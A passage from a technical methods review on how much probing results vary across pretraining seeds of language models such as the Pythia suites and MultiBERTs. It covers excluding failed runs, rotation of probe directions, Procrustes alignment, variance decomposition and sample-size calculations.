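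Other methods confirm the finding. Kishino and colleagues found that the predictions of seeds 3 and 4 differed much more from those of the other seeds than the other seeds' predictions differed from each other. Van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the weights to sort checkpoints into five states. Normal runs went through the states in order, while the two outliers entered the third state too early, missed the usual step to the fourth and later fell back. The deviation began long before accuracy dropped, but predicting final accuracy from the states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so it is no use as an early warning.

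Even without these two runs, the 410M models vary more than the others. Their first change of state came at step 18,000 on average, plus or minus 22,600 steps, while the variation at the smaller sizes was 700 steps or less.

A loss spike does not always ruin a run. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a 300B-parameter model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to chance. One of the five runs by Chang and colleagues had a small, temporary rise in loss about halfway through, and they kept that run in their analysis.

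### When to exclude a run

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites an experiment in which Chowdhery and colleagues replayed the same batches from different checkpoints and the spikes did not recur. Bad data alone therefore can't explain the spikes, and the state of the model matters too. If a recipe sometimes leads to such states, the failed runs are among its results, and a claim about everything it produces has to include them.

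Developers rarely release failed runs, so most public models have passed a selection that seeds 3 and 4 did not. In the first training phase of the 375B-parameter *K2-Horizon* (2026), 69% of the spike episodes occurred on branches that its developers later discarded. According to a copy of the Pythia documentation on Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI trained Pythia-1B in a different 16-bit format from the rest of the family because the usual one led to an irrecoverable loss spike. For claims about the models people use, it is therefore reasonable to leave out seeds 3 and 4 when estimating how much *successfully trained* models vary.

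The danger lies in excluding runs because of the result under study. Suppose that eight runs have probe scores around 80, with a standard deviation of 1, and two have scores of 70. Dropping the two cuts the standard deviation from about 4 to 1, and if the low scores were the reason for dropping them, the new figure means nothing. A few rules avoid this:

- Exclude any run that did not follow the recipe, whatever its score. Examples are the 14M seed 0, with its different corpus, and the retrained Pythia-160M in which Tang and colleagues found a different learning-rate schedule.
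- If only one checkpoint is faulty, drop the checkpoint and keep the run. Kishino and colleagues did this with step 116,000 of Pythia-1B, where the weights jump away from those of both neighbouring checkpoints.
- Judge failed training by the loss curve or by benchmarks unrelated to the probed property. Fix the criterion before probing, and apply it to every size and condition.
- Name the excluded runs and give the results with and without them. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) identifies its two collapsed runs by architecture and setting and gives their final accuracies, 17% and 10%.

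Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at every size without noting that seed 3 is an outlier at 410M. Four of their ten pairs of 410M models include that seed, which probably makes the 410M models look less convergent than normal runs of that size are.

The failure rate is itself a result, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. With two failures in ten, the 95% interval for the true rate is 3% to 56%.

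Failed runs are not outliers if they are common. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and output layer of a 0.5B-parameter model with 80 different seeds and continued training on a mixture containing 10% multiple-choice questions. The resulting models fell into two groups, one with almost no correct answers and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing, so the average described neither group. In a separate experiment on addition, with hundreds of small models, they instead reported the share of runs that succeeded and the mean accuracy of those runs. The same two numbers would suit a probe score that splits into groups across seeds.

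## Whether the same layers and directions carry the property

Probe scores in the MultiBERTs and the PolyPythias follow much the same curves from seed to seed. But anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model or edit its activations also needs to know which layers and directions carry the property, and these can differ between two runs with identical scores.

### Equal scores from different directions

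A linear probe multiplies an activation vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds an offset $b$, and picks the class with the highest result. Suppose a second model has the vector $Rh$ wherever the first has $h$, where $R$ is an invertible matrix (its inverse $R^{-1}$ undoes its effect). A probe with weights $WR^{-1}$ then computes

$$(WR^{-1})(Rh)+b=Wh+b$$

for every input. It makes the same predictions as the first probe, so it has the same accuracy and F1. In two dimensions, imagine a model in which the first number is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and a second model with the two numbers swapped. The first probe has weights (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, yet the probes agree on every word.

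The training loss does little to constrain the orientation of a transformer's internal vectors, so directions can differ between seeds. Rotating all the vectors that pass between layers and adjusting the weights to match would leave the output unchanged, apart from some details of normalisation.

The algebra describes what a probe can achieve, but training real probes adds penalties that can depend on $R$. A penalty on the squared size of the weights stays the same if $R$ is a rotation, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Stretching the activations does affect the penalty, since doubling them lets weights half as large give the same output.

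By contrast, the codelength probes of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues are sensitive to rotation but not to stretching. Their prior has one scale for each input coordinate and favours probes that ignore most coordinates. Stretching a coordinate doesn't change the codelength, because its scale can shrink to match. Rotation can make the codelength much longer. A property that sits on one of 768 coordinates needs one large weight, but after a random rotation it needs 768 weights of about 0.036 each, and the probe can't drop any of them without fitting the data less well. Two models could therefore encode a property equally well and still have different codelengths.

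These probes also take a weighted sum of all layers as input, so the derivation applies to them only if the same $R$ relates the two models at every layer.

### The angle between two probes

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues treat a trained probe as a description of the part of activation space that holds a property. A probe for $c$ classes has $c$ directions, which span a subspace. To compare probes A and B, they compute orthonormal bases $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ of the two subspaces and take the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the product:

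$$Q_A^\top Q_B=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad \varphi_i=\arccos\sigma_i$$

For two single directions, this is the ordinary angle between two lines. The result stays the same if a probe mixes or rescales its directions within the subspace, but it changes if $R$ rotates the activations, which is the case that matters when comparing seeds.

They applied this to nine properties: the seven that van der Wal and colleagues later probed in the PolyPythias, plus question answering and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another). They trained 2,610 probes on 290 models (58 checkpoints for each of five BERT seeds).

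F1 differed little between seeds. For question answering, this similarity is uninformative because the linear probe stayed near the 50% baseline for all five seeds.

Depth, measured as the average layer number weighted by how much the probe draws on each layer, also varied little. By the end of training, topic was in the lower layers, syntax towards the middle, and sentiment and inference higher up. But probes with the same average depth can use different layers. A probe that uses only layer 6 has the same average as one that uses layers 3 and 9 equally, and the part-of-speech probes in particular drew on many layers.

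The angles between seeds stayed above 80 degrees throughout training. The five new early runs appear to have used the same data in the same order. If so, different initial weights were enough to produce the large angles.

In a space of 768 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, which puts the typical angle at about 88 degrees. The chance level is lower for subspaces, because with more directions some will partly line up. Averaged over all the angles, it is about 82 degrees for 20 classes and 77 degrees for 51. An angle above 80 degrees is therefore roughly what chance would give for these tasks, and does not by itself show that each seed encodes parts of speech in its own way.

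Two models that encode the same information can also have probes at chance-level angles. If we copy a BERT model, rotate the copy's activations at random and adjust its weights to compensate, the two models compute the same function, but their probes are nearly perpendicular. So although an angle of 60 degrees, like the one between runs with the same initial weights, is evidence of shared directions, an angle of 85 degrees is compatible with the models encoding identical information, unrelated information or anything in between.

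Angles between subspaces within a model are more useful for comparing seeds than angles across models. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the subspaces for parts of speech and for grammatical relations overlap heavily. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angle between them, so researchers can measure it in each seed and compare the results directly.

### Transferring a probe

To find out whether two models carry a property in the same way up to a change of coordinates, a researcher can align them first and then move the probe across:

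1. Run both models on the same text, separate from the probe's training and test data. Store the activations as matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$, with one row per token, and subtract the mean from each column.
2. Find the rotation that brings B's activations closest to A's. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\lVert H_BO-H_A\rVert_F=UV^\top,\quad\text{where } H_B^\top H_A=U\Sigma V^\top$$

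3. Apply A's probe, without retraining, to B's aligned activations on the test data.
4. Compare the score with that of B's own probe, with A's probe on B *without* alignment, and with A's probe after an alignment fitted to shuffled rows.

Suppose a probe trained on model B scores 90 on B, while a probe trained on model A scores 35 on B without alignment and 88 after the two models' activations are aligned. The two models then encode the property in nearly the same way but in different coordinates. If the aligned score is only 60, B still encodes the property, but the property relates to everything else in the activations differently than it does in A.

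*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. The probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on those about programming code and language identification. Retraining the probes on the same features restored the scores on those datasets, so the information was still there and only the probes' original weights no longer fit. Two seeds of one model size should be easier to align than these two models, which differ in size.

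Success with a rotation is stronger evidence than success with a general linear map, because a rotation preserves all distances while a general linear map can also stretch and flatten. Success with a flexible non-linear map may mean very little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) looked for a given algorithm, rather than a second network, inside five seeds of Pythia-410M, including both outlier runs (3 and 4). Non-linear maps found a perfect match in most of the seeds, and one of the exceptions had never learned the task. Maps that transform an *untrained* network also seemed to depend on the same names appearing in the maps' training and evaluation data, which suggests that such a map can memorise part of the answer.

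A good fit between activations doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer, either. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, fine-tuned pairs of MultiBERTs on three classification tasks, mapped the last-layer sentence vectors of one model to those of the other, and passed them to the second model's classifier. Three kinds of map gave very different results:

| Map | Distance after alignment, inference task | Accuracy, inference (3 classes) | Accuracy, sentiment (2 classes) | Accuracy, paraphrase (2 classes) |
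|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.102 | 37% | 54% | 46% |
| Invertible neural network | 0.046 | 76% | 74% | 86% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.037 | 30% | 64% | 54% |

The ordinary network came closest to the target vectors, but its accuracy on the inference task was below the 33% expected from guessing. A study should therefore report the transferred score as well as the alignment error.

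The poor result for linear regression suggests that linear probes transfer poorly between seeds, though fine-tuned models are a hard case. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning pushed the deep layers of different seeds further apart, roughly doubling the largest distance. Before fine-tuning, all 25 MultiBERTs aligned well in layers 1 to 6, at a distance of about 0.02, and less well in the higher layers, where the distance rose from 0.03 to over 0.06. The distance isn't scaled by how much the activations vary in each layer, so some of the rise may come from larger activations.

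*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) applies the receiving model's own probe to activations mapped from a donor model. It reports two versions of this test across 42 model pairs. One uses the receiver's best probe, and the other picks a probe from any of the receiver's layers after alignment. The second version can only support the weaker claim that *some* layer's probe works on the mapped activations.

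Unlike models pretrained from different seeds, models that descend from one another share a starting point, so a probe may transfer between them without any alignment of their representations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied a base model's safety probe unchanged to its successors, and the probe still worked although the safety direction had rotated. This is possible because a probe that is off by 60 degrees still picks up half of the signal along the new direction ($\cos 60° = 0.5$), which can be enough if the classes are well separated.

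### A random rotation or shared axes

How different are the coordinates of two seeds? Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on seed 1 of Pythia-70M and applied it to the other eight seeds. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. At most layers, the reconstructions for the other seeds were worse than guessing the average vector, with explained variance as low as −2.11. After a Procrustes rotation to align the seeds, explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99. Alignment also raised explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73 between two checkpoints of one run, steps 3,000 and 143,000.

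The rotations between seeds looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for random rotations in 512 dimensions. Their eigenvalues also had the distribution expected of random rotations. McCann concludes that models trained from different seeds compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation.

The evidence for "the same function up to rotation" is weaker than the reconstruction scores suggest. In a small companion model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations gave an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, so a high value doesn't require matching content. A more demanding test is whether each learned direction activates on the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia-70M, rotation raised this correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is still far from 1.

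Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on each seed had output directions that, without any alignment, matched across seeds with an average cosine of about 0.92. These directions lie in the same space as the activations, so a random rotation should have scrambled them too, leaving a best match of about 0.16. One possible explanation is that all the autoencoders started from the same initial values and moved little from them.

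de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, asked whether individual coordinates, or units, mean similar things in different models. For each unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in the other on a set of training sentences, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after rotating one model at random. If units had no special status, the rotation would make no difference.

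Rotating the units slightly reduced the match between models. The average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models fell from 0.27 with the original units to 0.25 after rotation, with a drop in all 12 pairs. A second seed of Pythia-160M matched better, at 0.30, but the drop was about the same size. In pairs of PolyPythias at five sizes, the gap between original and rotated units grew from almost nothing at the start of training to between 0.009 and 0.017 at the end. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than the original units, so most of what the models share lies along directions other than those units.

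McCann's distance measures whether unit 7 in one seed corresponds to unit 7 in the other, while de Varda and colleagues test whether it corresponds to *any* unit. If the second seed had exactly the same units in a shuffled order, de Varda and colleagues' matching would be perfect, but McCann's distance from the identity would still be about 32. The eigenvalues wouldn't reveal the shuffle either, because a large random shuffle also has eigenvalues spread around the circle.

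McCann checked for shuffling and found an average distance of 29.6 from the nearest reordering of the units. McCann attributes the drop from 32 to the search for the best match, which would find a somewhat closer reordering even for a random matrix. But a rough calculation for random matrices of this size gives about 29.9, or 29.7 if the search may also flip signs. McCann's figure is slightly below both, so it may partly reflect shared axes. A nearly random rotation with a slight tendency to line up units would fit both sets of results.

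A likely source of that preference is Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. De Varda and colleagues suggested this but didn't test it. They also found that linear readouts of linguistic features concentrate on fewer units in the original coordinates than after a random rotation. Codelength favours probes that use few coordinates, so this concentration probably lowers it. Rotating a model's activations before probing would show by how much.

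The disagreement matters little for a probing study, because on either account, comparing raw directions or unit numbers between seeds is nearly uninformative until the representations are aligned. Neither paper transferred a trained linguistic probe between seeds, so it is not yet known how well that works in the PolyPythias. The activations and the rotation take little compute, and at 70M parameters the experiment would run on a laptop.

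### On time, but in a different layer

Two models can agree or differ in other ways besides direction. Trott distinguishes five kinds of correspondence between models, developed for circuits and attention heads. They apply to probing as follows.

| Correspondence | Question for a probing study | Does it survive a rotation of the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Can a probe extract the property in every seed? | yes |
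| Developmental | Does the score rise at the same point in training? | yes |
| Positional | Is the property clearest at the same layer or relative depth? | yes |
| Relational | Does it stand in the same relation to other properties, such as overlapping with one of them? | yes |
| Configurational | Does the probe use the same directions? | no |

Trott tested two of these, developmental and positional, on a simple component. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that decides how much each token draws on earlier ones, and a "1-back" head attends mainly to the token immediately before. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott scored each head by its average attention to the previous token,

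$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to token $j$. The text came from ten English stories, and the models were nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes.

In every seed, strong 1-back attention appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000. Attention curves from models of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those from different sizes at 0.95. However, any two curves that start near zero and rise once will correlate highly. In larger models, the attention tended to start rising slightly earlier, rise more steeply and peak higher. The checkpoints are too sparse around the rise to show whether one seed was a few hundred steps ahead of another.

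The location of the strongest heads was less consistent across seeds. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they showed only some tendency towards the middle layers. The positional results also depended on the measure. They changed when Trott divided 1-back attention by a head's attention to the current token, although the timing results held.

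*Start Making Sense(s)* found the same pattern for a task closer to probing. Rivière and Trott gave pairs of phrases, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", to the nine 14M seeds. They measured the distance between the two vectors for "lamb" and tested how well such distances predicted people's judgements of how related the two meanings are. They also tracked which heads attended from "lamb" to the word that determines its meaning.

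In all nine seeds, both the predictions and the attention changed sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the deciding word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In the standard 14M model, disabling two such heads in layer 3 made the predictions clearly worse, so those heads contribute to the predictions in that model. Rivière and Trott did not repeat that test on the other seeds, so the only evidence of which heads may contribute there is the attention patterns.

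Such shifts are easy in a transformer because each layer adds its output to a running sum that later layers can read. Layer 4 can often do the computation that layer 3 does in another run, as long as the result is ready before a later layer uses it. An average location of 3.5 would describe none of the nine models, so it is more accurate to report how many seeds have the property at each layer. A claim such as "around the middle of the network" is also more likely to hold than one that names a layer.

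The BERT results, where average depth varied little, are consistent with this. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured where a probe can read a property, and information that one layer adds to the running sum usually remains readable in several layers above. The head that supplies the information can therefore shift by a layer between seeds, with the average depth at which probes can read it barely changing.

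Before attributing a difference in best layer to the seed, researchers should check how much the best layer varies within one model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* chose the best layer for its safety probe eight times for each base model, leaving out a different group of data each time. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in a 14B Qwen model. When several layers score almost equally, a small change in the data is enough to change which one scores highest. Two seeds with best layers of 14 and 20 might therefore have nearly the same scores across all layers, and plotting those scores for each seed would show this.

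## Separating seed variance from probe and test-set noise

If ten pretraining runs have different probe scores, the seed may be the reason. But a second probe trained on any one of these runs would also score slightly differently from the first, and so would the same probe on other test sentences. To find out how much the pretraining seed changes a score, a study has to measure these other effects and subtract them.

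| Source of spread | What changes | What reduces its effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | the model itself | more runs |
| Probe seed | the probe's initial weights and the order of its training examples | more probes per run, or more runs |
| Train/test split | which labelled examples the probe learns from and which ones test it | more splits |
| Finite test set | which examples happen to be available for testing | more test examples |

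For some probes, the probe seed has no effect. If a linear probe has a penalty on the squared size of its weights, exactly one set of weights minimises its training loss, and training for long enough finds it from any starting point. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on images, and its test accuracy varied by less than 0.01%. Repeating such a probe with new seeds is pointless, because the repeats will agree closely whether or not the result is reliable. Varying the probe's training examples is a better test of reliability.

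### Seeds that leave the model unchanged

When a probing paper mentions "three random seeds", it often means probe seeds or data splits. Three papers from 2026 show the difference.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether models encode who is supposed to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). They trained each probe with three seeds on seven released models. The seed could affect the results because the probes have no weight penalty and stop after a fixed number of passes through the data. Across seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.064, or about three of the 48 test items. When they resampled the test items instead, the 95% intervals for individual results were 0.23 to 0.42 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.11. The choice of items therefore matters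 at least as much as the probe seed.

Neither check involves retraining a model. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the best probe score was 0.938 before instruction tuning and 0.833 after it, a difference of five items. Three probe seeds can't show whether the score would drop as much in a model from another pretraining run.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on 11 models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Their three seeds determine which questions go into the training and test sets. For ten of the 11 models, the standard deviation across seeds was below 0.02 in AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. This shows that the probes' performance does not depend on a lucky selection of questions.

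Cho and colleagues also ran t-tests across the seeds to compare the probes with other methods. These tests treat the splits as independent samples, although they all divide the same questions. With enough splits, almost any difference would become statistically significant, even with no new questions or models. The probes work on all 11 models, which come from five families, and this is better evidence that they generalize. But each model comes from a single pretraining run, so an AUC of 0.94 for a 7B Qwen model and 0.95 for a 14B one is not evidence that size affects the result.

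The choice of split can also shift when a model appears to learn something. This happened in the single OLMo-2 run that Reblitz-Richardson probed, where each test set had only 40 sentence pairs. If someone probed four pretraining runs, each with a different split, and found a similar spread of onset steps, the splits alone might explain it.

### Several probes on every run

A nested design separates the pretraining seed from the probe seed by training several probes on each run. The score of probe $p$ on run $s$ is then

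$$y_{sp}=\mu+a_s+b_{sp}$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the training recipe, $a_s$ is the amount by which run $s$ differs from it, and $b_{sp}$ is the extra deviation of one probe. Averaging $k$ probes on a run leaves $a_s$ unchanged, because all of them share it, while the probe deviations partly cancel. The variance of a run's mean is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_s)=\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{probe}}}{k}$$

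To estimate the between-seed variance:

1. Calculate the variance of the $k$ scores within each run, and average it over the runs. This estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{probe}}$.
2. Calculate the variance of the run means.
3. Divide the result of step 1 by $k$ and subtract it from the result of step 2.

For example, if ten runs with five probes each have a standard deviation of 1.0 F1 points within runs and 0.8 between run means, the between-seed variance is $0.64-1.0/5=0.44$, or a standard deviation of 0.66 points. A negative result means that the runs differ no more than probe noise alone would explain, and researchers usually report it as zero.

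If the study also varies the train/test split, every run should use the same set of splits. A difficult split then lowers all the run means equally, so it does not look like a difference between seeds. Step 1 should begin by subtracting each split's average over all runs from that split's scores. The total divisor then becomes $(n-1)(k-1)$ for $n$ runs and $k$ splits.

The average over $n$ runs, with $k$ probes each, has a variance of $(\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\sigma^2_{\text{probe}}/k)/n$. With a single run, even a thousand probes do not reduce $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$. Sellam and colleagues treat nested seeds similarly, averaging over the inner seeds and using the pretraining run as the unit of analysis.

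How many probes per run are worthwhile depends on their cost. If adding a run costs $C_{\text{run}}$, mostly for downloading the model and extracting its activations, and a probe costs $C_{\text{probe}}$, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{run}}}{C_{\text{probe}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{probe}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}}$$

If a run takes as much compute as 20 probes and the probe variance is half the between-seed variance, this gives about three probes per run. Estimating the probe variance requires at least two.

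### Five classifiers on each of 25 BERT models

Sellam and colleagues used this design to measure gender bias in the 25 MultiBERTs. Their classifier, in effect a probe, is a small two-layer network that predicts from frozen BERT activations whether two expressions refer to the same person or thing. They trained it on OntoNotes, an annotated text corpus, and tested it on Winogender, a set of template sentences that combine 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns.

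For each occupation, they scored how strongly the classifier's decisions favoured one gender, then correlated these scores with the occupations' gender balance in US labour statistics. A correlation of zero means that the decisions do not follow the real gender balance, and a higher one means that they follow it more closely.

Each run had five classifiers, trained with different initial weights and data orders. The classifiers' accuracy was similar for all runs, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The average correlation for each run's five classifiers had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11 across runs.

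Sellam and colleagues estimated the spread to expect if pretraining made no difference by repeatedly drawing five scores at random, regardless of which run each came from. The averages of these sets had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

It is tempting to treat 0.05 as the classifier noise, but the pooled scores contain the differences between runs as well. An average of five random scores has a fifth of the variance of one score, so the two published figures give two equations:

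$$\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\sigma^2_{\text{probe}}=5\times0.05^2=0.0125$$

$$\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{probe}}}{5}=0.11^2=0.0121$$

Solving them gives a between-seed variance of 0.0120 and a classifier variance of 0.0005. The pretraining seed would then account for 96% of the variance in a single classifier's score.

That percentage is imprecise because it depends on a small difference between two rounded numbers. The 0.11 could be anything from 0.105 to 0.115, and the 0.05 anything from 0.045 to 0.055. With 0.105 and 0.055, the between-seed variance is 0.0100 and the classifier variance is 0.0051, so the seed's share is 66%. Other values within the rounding put it at 100%.

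The main finding holds across this range. Even at 66%, the variance of the run means is about 11 times what classifier noise alone would produce. Averaging five classifiers removes much of that noise, so the seed accounts for at least 91% of the variance of the run means.

As a check, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on each of five runs. Four of the runs looked more alike than before, which suggests that classifier noise had caused some of the earlier differences and that the pretraining seed accounts for not quite 100% of them. The fifth run still stood out, with a correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.37 for one of the others.

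If run means are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.11, about one in five randomly chosen pairs of runs will differ by at least 0.20, as these two models do. If the two models had come from different training methods, with one run of each, the gap would have looked like an effect of the method.

### Lucky on one test set, average on another

All 25 MultiBERTs were scored on the same 60 occupations, so a run could have a high bias correlation because it is more biased in general or because it happens to be more biased on these occupations. Jordan studied the same ambiguity in image classifiers.

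Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The best run on the first half scored no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

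The higher-scoring runs did better mostly because they got more of the borderline images right by chance. One such image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. A run that got one of them right was no more likely to get the other right. Both were correct in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the outcomes were independent.

This gives a way to subtract test-set noise. For $n$ test examples, let $c_{si}$ be 1 if run $s$ gets example $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. Jordan estimates the variance in accuracy that would remain on an unlimited test set as

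$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathrm{acc}_s)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_s(c_{si})\right)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_s$ is the accuracy of run $s$ and both variances are taken over runs. The sum is the variance that independent errors would produce. An example that every run gets right adds nothing to it, while one that half the runs get right adds the most.

For the image classifier, the correction reduces the standard deviation from 0.149 to 0.033 points. With four passes through the training data instead of 64, it only reduces it from 0.56 to 0.52, because those runs really do differ in quality.

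A probing study can separate these sources of variance using only a table of right and wrong answers for each run. Suppose ten runs are tested on 1,000 sentences, with one label each, and their accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.0 points. If the variance of $c_{si}$ across runs averages 0.06 per sentence, independent errors account for $0.06/1000=0.00006$ of the total variance of 0.0001. The remaining 0.00004 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

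The usual binomial formula for the error of an accuracy is no substitute, because it assumes that each run has its own random test set. For 62.6% accuracy on Winogender's 720 sentences, it gives an error of 1.8 points, which is larger than the 1.2-point spread between the runs.

Jordan's formula assumes independent test examples, but words from the same sentence are not independent. For word-level tasks, a simpler method is to divide the test *sentences* at random into two halves, score every run on both, and calculate the covariance of the two sets of scores across runs. Test-set noise is independent between the halves, so it doesn't contribute to the covariance. Scoring the two halves with separately trained probes removes probe noise as well, so the covariance estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$.

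It would be wrong to conclude from the image results that pretraining seeds never matter. Jordan found large real differences in two situations:

- **Unstable training.** Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-large on a paraphrase task, the standard deviation was 2.24 points before the correction and 2.08 after it. For the smaller BERT-base, it fell from 0.80 to 0.21.
- **Test data unlike the training data.** Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, varied little on ordinary test images. On three test sets with different kinds of images, the corrected variance was at least six times as large.

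Winogender is an example of the second case, since the classifier is trained on ordinary text and tested on template sentences. Sellam and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuned MultiBERTs. On an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another, two models agreed on 93.6% of examples if they shared a pretraining seed and 90.1% if they didn't. On examples designed to defeat a common shortcut, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Probes tested on text like their training text may therefore show less seed variation than probes tested on unusual sentences.

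It is unknown how much of the 0.11 on Winogender would remain with other occupations. A correlation of 0.45 over 60 occupations has a standard error of about 0.10, but part of this error is common to all runs and does not add to the spread between them. Comparing the run means on two random halves of the occupations would give a first answer.

### How large the test set should be

A larger test set reduces this noise directly. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how much data it takes to tell two probing results apart. In one experiment, they predicted whether a sentence was in the past or present tense, using vectors from either BERT or GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. They estimated the comparison's statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference, for which the usual target is 80%.

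When two accuracies differed by about 3 points, a test set of 1,024 sentences was too small, but one of 4,096 was large enough. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. The difference was about 13 points on a word-order task, and 256 test sentences were enough.

They also propose a formula for the size of the probe's training set, based on a theoretical limit on how much worse a probe trained on limited data can perform than the best possible one. Its estimates are very conservative. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million training sentences, depending on the pilot data, when about 16,000 were enough in practice. Repeatedly sampling from pilot data, as they did to estimate power, is a more useful guide.

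These sample sizes are for comparing one particular BERT model with one set of GloVe vectors. With a million test sentences, a study could reliably detect a tiny difference between any two MultiBERTs, but it would still have only two runs. In the earlier example, where the real spread between runs was about 0.6 points, 1,000 test sentences add noise of about 0.8 points per run and 10,000 add about 0.2. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 sentences is worthwhile, but after that, extra runs will usually help more than extra sentences.

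### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a study compares two training recipes, with $n$ separate runs of each, and the run means have a standard deviation of $s$ within each group. The difference between the two group averages then has a variance of $2s^2/n$. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, $\Delta$ must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for $n$ gives

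$$n\approx\frac{2\times2.8^2\times s^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

On Winogender, $s$ is 0.11. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in the bias correlation therefore takes $16\times0.0121/0.01\approx19.4$, or about 20 runs of *each* recipe. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take nearly 80 runs of each.

The next table does the calculation in reverse, starting from the number of runs in each public suite. It includes a small-sample correction, which matters most with five runs.

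| Runs per group | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations | Equivalent on Winogender |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (as in Mistral) | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| 10 (as in the PolyPythias) | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 25 (as in the MultiBERTs) | 0.8 | 0.09 |

Using more classifiers per run would help little. If the seed's share is at the low end of its range, going from five classifiers to an unlimited number would only reduce the number of runs needed from about 18 to 16. Using a single classifier would raise it to about 24.

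The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of $s$. With 25 runs, the 95% interval for the variance gives a required number of runs between 12 and 38. If the same 0.11 came from a five-run pilot, the range would be 7 to about 160. A small pilot can therefore show that a comparison would need far too many runs, but it can't give a precise number.

Comparisons within the same runs can need far fewer runs. Sellam and colleagues tested a method for reducing gender bias by applying it to each MultiBERT, so every run served as its own baseline. In this design, $s$ is the standard deviation across runs of the change within each run, and the factor of 16 falls to 8.

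## Testing a difference with the Multi-Bootstrap

The sample-size formulas help in planning a study. Analyzing the scores requires an interval or a test that accounts for both the limited number of runs and the limited test set. Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose and released a Python library for it with the MultiBERTs.

### Drawing runs and examples

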